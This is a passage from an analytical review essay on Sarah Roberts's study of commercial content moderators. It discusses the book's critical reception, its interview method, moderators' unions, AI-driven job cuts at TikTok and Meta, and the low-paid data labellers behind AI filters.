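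The pandemic therefore supported Roberts's view of the software available in 2020. But it was an unusually hard test, because the companies had only days to prepare and lost many of the people who would have corrected the software's mistakes.

### Language models and job cuts

Large language models have weakened the technical part of her argument. An older classifier needed thousands of labelled examples for each rule, and engineers had to retrain it when the rule changed. A language model can apply a written rule, including its exceptions, directly to a new post. OpenAI described using GPT-4 this way in 2023, and in October 2025 it released downloadable models that classify posts according to whatever written policy a company gives them. Meta reported in 2025 that language models were outperforming human reviewers in some policy areas. It was also using them to take posts out of the review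 queue when they were very unlikely to break a rule, which reduces reviewers' work, whereas Roberts described automation adding to it.

It is no longer safe to claim in general that machines cannot judge new or culturally specific material. But models still make mistakes, and one that performs well in one language or policy area may not do so in another. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) finds that the division of work between algorithms and people keeps running into limits.

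A company may dismiss moderators before software can do the job as well as they do, or keep them after it can do the job better. According to the workers' union, TikTok planned in 2025 to replace about 150 moderation and safety staff in Berlin with AI and contractors. That summer it put several hundred British jobs at risk and said it would move some of the work to other European offices and outside firms. A contractor in Barcelona cut about 2,000 jobs after losing work from Meta. In March 2026 Meta said it would use more AI for enforcement and rely less on outside contractors, but people would still make the highest-risk decisions.

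Some of these lost jobs went to cheaper or more distant workers rather than to machines, much as MegaTech's spam and pornography queues had gone to India. Companies can also need fewer moderators because they decide to moderate less. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on several political subjects and stopped using software to search for less serious violations, leaving users to report them.

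Roberts suspected that companies also preferred software because people can resist a rule, make their own choices or talk to journalists and regulators. If a language model had applied MegaTech's policy, nobody in Breen's position would have argued about blackface at the weekly meeting. Gillespie writes in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should".

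Roberts herself accepted that the number of moderators might fall. Powell and Van Buren report that in 2019 she thought human oversight was unlikely to disappear soon but might decrease, and in 2021 she wrote that automated tools "may one day largely supersede" people. European Union law now guarantees some human involvement. When a user complains about a removal, every platform except the smallest must have qualified staff supervise the decision and may not leave it to software alone. The law sets no minimum for the number of staff or the time they spend on each complaint.

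## What reviewers and later scholars accepted and disputed

Most reviewers accepted Roberts's account of what moderators do and how badly their employers treat them. Critics objected mainly that the book drew on too few interviews and left out senior managers at the platforms and moderators who organised.

### What reviewers valued

Gerrard considers mental health perhaps the book's most significant subject. She writes that the "prevalence of mental health issues" unites moderators in every kind of job. The interviews show distress in very different jobs, but Roberts didn't measure how common it was. Gerrard also credits Roberts's research with influencing company policies, journalism, documentary films and moderators' lawsuits. Roberts was scientific adviser to *The Cleaners*, a 2018 documentary about moderators, which confirms the link to film. Gerrard doesn't explain how the research influenced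 the lawsuits.

Akgul, a political scientist, was more interested in Roberts's challenge to older theories of work. The sociologist Manuel Castells and others had expected the information age to bring flexible jobs with higher status and more leisure. For moderators, flexibility meant short contracts, and Roberts concludes that such changes have been "of benefit almost solely to employers and corporate interests" (p. 196, quoted in Akgul). The MegaTech interviews support a narrower conclusion, because permanent staff there seem to have had jobs close to those Castells described, while contractors on the same campus did not.

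Jacobin's reviewer drew the more political lesson that moderation has produced a global class of workers who share insecure contracts, falling wages and rising quotas. But Powell and Van Buren report Roberts as saying that spreading the work around the world had created racial tensions instead of solidarity.

In *The dark underbelly of social media* (2019), his book of the week review for the *Observer*, John Naughton calls the book a "remarkable exploration" of an exploitative business. He credits journalists as well as scholars with exposing that business, which is fair, since a newspaper report gave Roberts the idea for her project. She added a name for the work, a classification of it and long interviews.

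The book was also reviewed in separate fields. Leilasadat Mirghaderi (2021), in *Ethnic and Racial Studies*, credits it with showing that online content is processed before people see it, and Natalia Kovalyova reviewed it for *Information & Culture*. In the press, the Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2019) described it as one of only a few books about moderators. The newspaper put their number at 150,000, 50% more than Roberts's own estimate. The *Los Angeles Review of Books*, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Facebook, Google, And Twitter Need Constant Moderation, But There’s A Human Cost* (2019), called social media "a remarkable dragnet" that captures nearly half of the world's $600 billion annual advertising budget. That share gives some idea of how much revenue the platforms were protecting.

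### What a dozen interviews can show

Juan Sebastiàn Carbonell, who reviewed the book for the French journal *Les Mondes du Travail*, was less satisfied with its method. He complained that Roberts says little about how she carried out the study except that it took eight years, and that she dwells on a few individuals and never says how many moderators she met.

Much of the missing detail is in her dissertation, which describes the recruitment, the questions and the first seven interviews. But readers of the book shouldn't need the dissertation to learn how many people she interviewed, and the dissertation predates the Manila interviews anyway. The omission misled at least one reader, David Wineberg, who refers to "her five or six interviews" in an online review, although Roberts interviewed five people in Manila alone.

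The small sample weakens some of Roberts's claims much more than others. One reliable witness is enough to establish that MegaTech had a rule about blackface. Three contractors who did not all work there at the same time described the same queue and lack of health insurance, which is good evidence of how the company organised the work. Interviews are also a good way to learn how people experience a job, and a questionnaire would probably not have produced Green's description of herself as a sin eater.

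But a dozen interviews can't show how common an experience is. If Roberts had picked twelve moderators at random and three had a particular illness, the rate among all moderators could, by the usual statistical standard, be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. She didn't pick her interviewees at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

The companies are largely responsible for Roberts's small sample. As The Drift notes, moderators signed nondisclosure agreements and rarely spoke freely to the press. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) used contacts from years of working at Facebook, Twitter and other companies to recruit 33 professionals for workshops on moderation, but she acknowledges that the most precarious workers are missing. Her better-placed participants were cautious too. Of the 17 who stayed anonymous, 11 were full-time employees of major technology companies at the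 time, compared with only one of the 16 who gave their names. Roberts did well to find a dozen people under these conditions, but the difficulty doesn't make her sample more representative.

### David Wineberg's complaints

Wineberg's review, by far the most hostile, is a reader's review on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, not a scholarly one. The same text appears among the advance readers' comments in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, where another reader also found the evidence thin. Wineberg calls the book "very superficial" and lists many complaints, some of which are wrong.

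He says Roberts describes three kinds of moderator, but she describes four. He attributes to Breen a remark that Santos made about spending eight hours in a "hole of filth" (p. 118, quoted in Akgul). He thinks she fails to connect moderation with the wider growth of insecure work, but Akgul admired the book partly for making that connection. He also dismisses the Manila chapter as bland and short of detail about working conditions, although it describes the moderators' rising quota and shrinking staff.

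Other complaints are fairer. Wineberg says Roberts neglects freelancers who earn a cent per decision, and her evidence is thinnest on microlabour. He objects that no moderator appears for the first 75 pages, which fits the page numbers other reviewers cite, though the earlier chapters do explain the job and who employs people to do it. He is also right that Roberts did not study trauma as a clinician would, though other researchers have since done so through diagnostic interviews.

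Wineberg makes his best point when he asks why Roberts never questioned MegaTech's senior management about the limits on contractors' terms. She did speak to executives elsewhere, including Rick Roth of OnlineExperts and a former executive of the news company. But her sources at MegaTech had broken nondisclosure agreements, and questions about their contracts might have helped the company identify them. That would have been a good reason not to ask management, though without their answers she could describe the policy but not establish its purpose.

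Blackwell's workshops partly fill this gap. Her participants included Del Harvey, formerly Twitter's vice-president for trust and safety, the industry's name for work on user safety. As a group, participants described company leaders who put growth first, were reluctant to invest in moderation and relied too heavily on outside labour. Their account fits Roberts's, and some of them were far more senior than the contractors she studied. The workshops don't show that any company outsourced moderation to avoid responsibility for injured workers. Roberts, who had worked for a time as a researcher at Twitter, also took part, so the study isn't fully independent of her.

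Wineberg objects that the book recommends nothing except further research. Gerrard, who admired the book, similarly says its last chapter leaves readers with questions about the future of moderation work. Roberts has made practical suggestions, such as blurring images, but readers who wanted a programme of reform from the book had reason to be disappointed.

### Moderators who organised

Carbonell and Wineberg both wanted more about moderators' efforts to organise. Carbonell points out that collective action was no longer rare in call centres. Unions in Germany, Sweden and Austria had also started Fair Crowd Work, a campaign for people who do small paid tasks online.

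In UCLA's *Groundbreaking Book on Commercial Content Moderation Published in French by La Découverte*, an interview from 2020, Roberts said that moderators had no general union because they were too widely dispersed around the world. But some had organised long before then. Casilli recounts in his preface that about 14,000 volunteers who ran and moderated AOL's online communities brought a class action, which ended in 2010 with a $15 million settlement, or a little over $1,000 each before legal costs if shared equally.

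Casilli argues that platforms would gladly have kept using unpaid volunteers, and that moderation became a paid job largely because moderators demanded it. This argument fits AOL better than YouTube, which already had a paid team in 2006. But the AOL volunteers had begun their campaign several years earlier, and it may have discouraged other companies from relying on free labour.

Moderators have organised more openly since the book came out. In May 2023, about 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported their demand that the companies acknowledge the harm the work does to workers. In April 2025, unions from several countries, including Kenya, Poland, Colombia and the Philippines, launched the Global Trade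 Union Alliance of Content Moderators to attempt the kind of cross-border organisation Roberts had found missing.

Job cuts have made organising harder. TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over a plan to replace them. In London, TikTok announced redundancies about a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that dismissed workers were still fighting back in November 2026.

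The dispute in Barcelona bears on Roberts's argument about distancing. Telus, the contractor that cut the jobs, agreed a redundancy package with the main unions, but a smaller union, FIST, has sued both Telus and Meta to have the dismissals cancelled. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), more than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. FIST calls the dismissals retaliation, whereas Telus attributes them to the end of its contract with Meta. If the court also holds Meta responsible, outsourcing will have protected the company less than Roberts feared.

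In the UCLA interview, Roberts compared moderators to refuse collectors, whom a city notices when they strike and rubbish piles up. Such a strike works only if nobody else can collect the rubbish. Platforms can now pass more of the moderators' work to software, or move it to another contractor, so they have less reason to bargain than in 2020.

### How scholars have used and revised her work

Casilli names the media scholar Lisa Nakamura, Tarleton Gillespie and several researchers who write in French among those who drew on Roberts's work. Some of their publications appeared before 2019, so her influence must have begun with her dissertation and articles. In one of the French studies, Nikos Smyrnaios and Emmanuel Marty looked at people who moderate comments on French news sites. These moderators do a job much like Green's, in a country Roberts had not studied.

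Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* came out a year before Roberts's book, from the same publisher. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, summarises his view that moderation is both impossible and necessary, and that companies treat it as menial work though it is central to what a platform does. Roberts would agree that it is important, but she concentrates on the people who apply the rules, while Gillespie concentrates on the platforms and the rules themselves. His book is therefore more useful for understanding decisions such as Facebook's removal of *The Terror of War*. Hers is the better guide to how moderators are affected, including why one of them, Breen, started drinking more.

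Casilli also broadens the explanation of why platforms moderate. Since the mid-2010s, he writes, governments have pressed them to help fight terrorism and public disorder, while some advertisers have threatened boycotts. These demands often conflict, which he thinks is partly why moderators' instructions are erratic. Advertisers are already central to Roberts's account, but moderation in response to government pressure is harder to explain as brand protection.

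Legal scholars have argued about whether research on moderation has kept up with the industry. Evelyn Douek, in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, called the standard academic picture "outdated and incomplete" because it concentrated on high-profile decisions about individual posts. A reply, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), disputes this and lists Roberts among the scholars who were already studying moderation in a broader context. Roberts did look beyond famous decisions to quotas, contracts and staffing firms, which are all parts of a system. The criticism that the research is outdated is harder to answer, because her MegaTech interviews describe a process from around 2012 that depended on users' flags, and platforms now find much more of the offending material with software.

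Blackwell notes that most research on the people who do moderation has concentrated on outsourced moderators, as Roberts did. She wants it to include policy staff, engineers, researchers and others, and describes the work of all these groups as care work, which employers tend to undervalue. She hopes that salaried staff and outsourced moderators will come to see their interests as shared. Santos's scepticism about MegaTech's permanent staff shows how difficult that could be.

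Blackwell also uses Roberts's term more narrowly than Roberts does. In one passage she defines commercial content moderation as outsourcing to companies in lower-wage regions, which would exclude both Breen and Green, who worked in California. Blackwell also cites a trade association's estimate of more than 100,000 trust and safety professionals worldwide, but this doesn't confirm Roberts's number because it includes compliance, policy and engineering staff.

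Powell and Van Buren put more emphasis on moderators' skill, arguing that moderators need to understand many languages and cultures. They cite Myanmar, where false rumours on Facebook set off deadly riots in 2014 and the company had too few Burmese speakers. But Santos called his job "factory work, almost" (quoted in Akgul). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can hire educated people and then have them make the same quick decision thousands of times. One of the Nairobi moderators Hellerstein interviewed had taught science to university students before he joined Sama.

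Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen, who studied Finnish moderators for *Re-humanizing the platform* (2020), argue that the work suffers when companies make people behave like machines, and that the job should leave room for care and judgement. Breen wanted to know what happened after he reported a child in danger, which suggests that he would have agreed.

### People who prepare data for AI

In a later chapter, Roberts extends her argument to AI, writing about products that companies present as automated but that depend on people sitting at computers. boundary 2 quotes her calling the enthusiasm for using AI everywhere "aspirational at its core".

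Work much like the moderation Roberts studied soon became part of developing generative AI. In January 2023, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, which also moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, to label text that described sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter to recognise such material. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, and some described lasting distress. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

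Much of what Roberts found applies to these workers too. They read disturbing material for low pay, and the customer could say they worked for somebody else. They have also organised alongside Facebook and TikTok moderators. But her definition of commercial content moderation doesn't cover them, because they were labelling examples for a machine to learn from, not deciding whether anybody's post went up or came down.

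The European Union's disclosure rules apply to platforms' decisions about users' posts, so a company can comply with them and reveal nothing about the people who label its training data. Labellers' jobs may also be less secure than moderators' jobs, because a labelling contract can end when the customer has enough examples, whereas moderation is needed as long as users keep posting.

Varied job titles make these workers harder to find. Casilli notes that Google calls people who do this work "raters" and Facebook calls them "reviewers", while other companies use titles such as "data analyst" or "intelligence expert". A survey that recruited only people who call themselves moderators would miss many of them.
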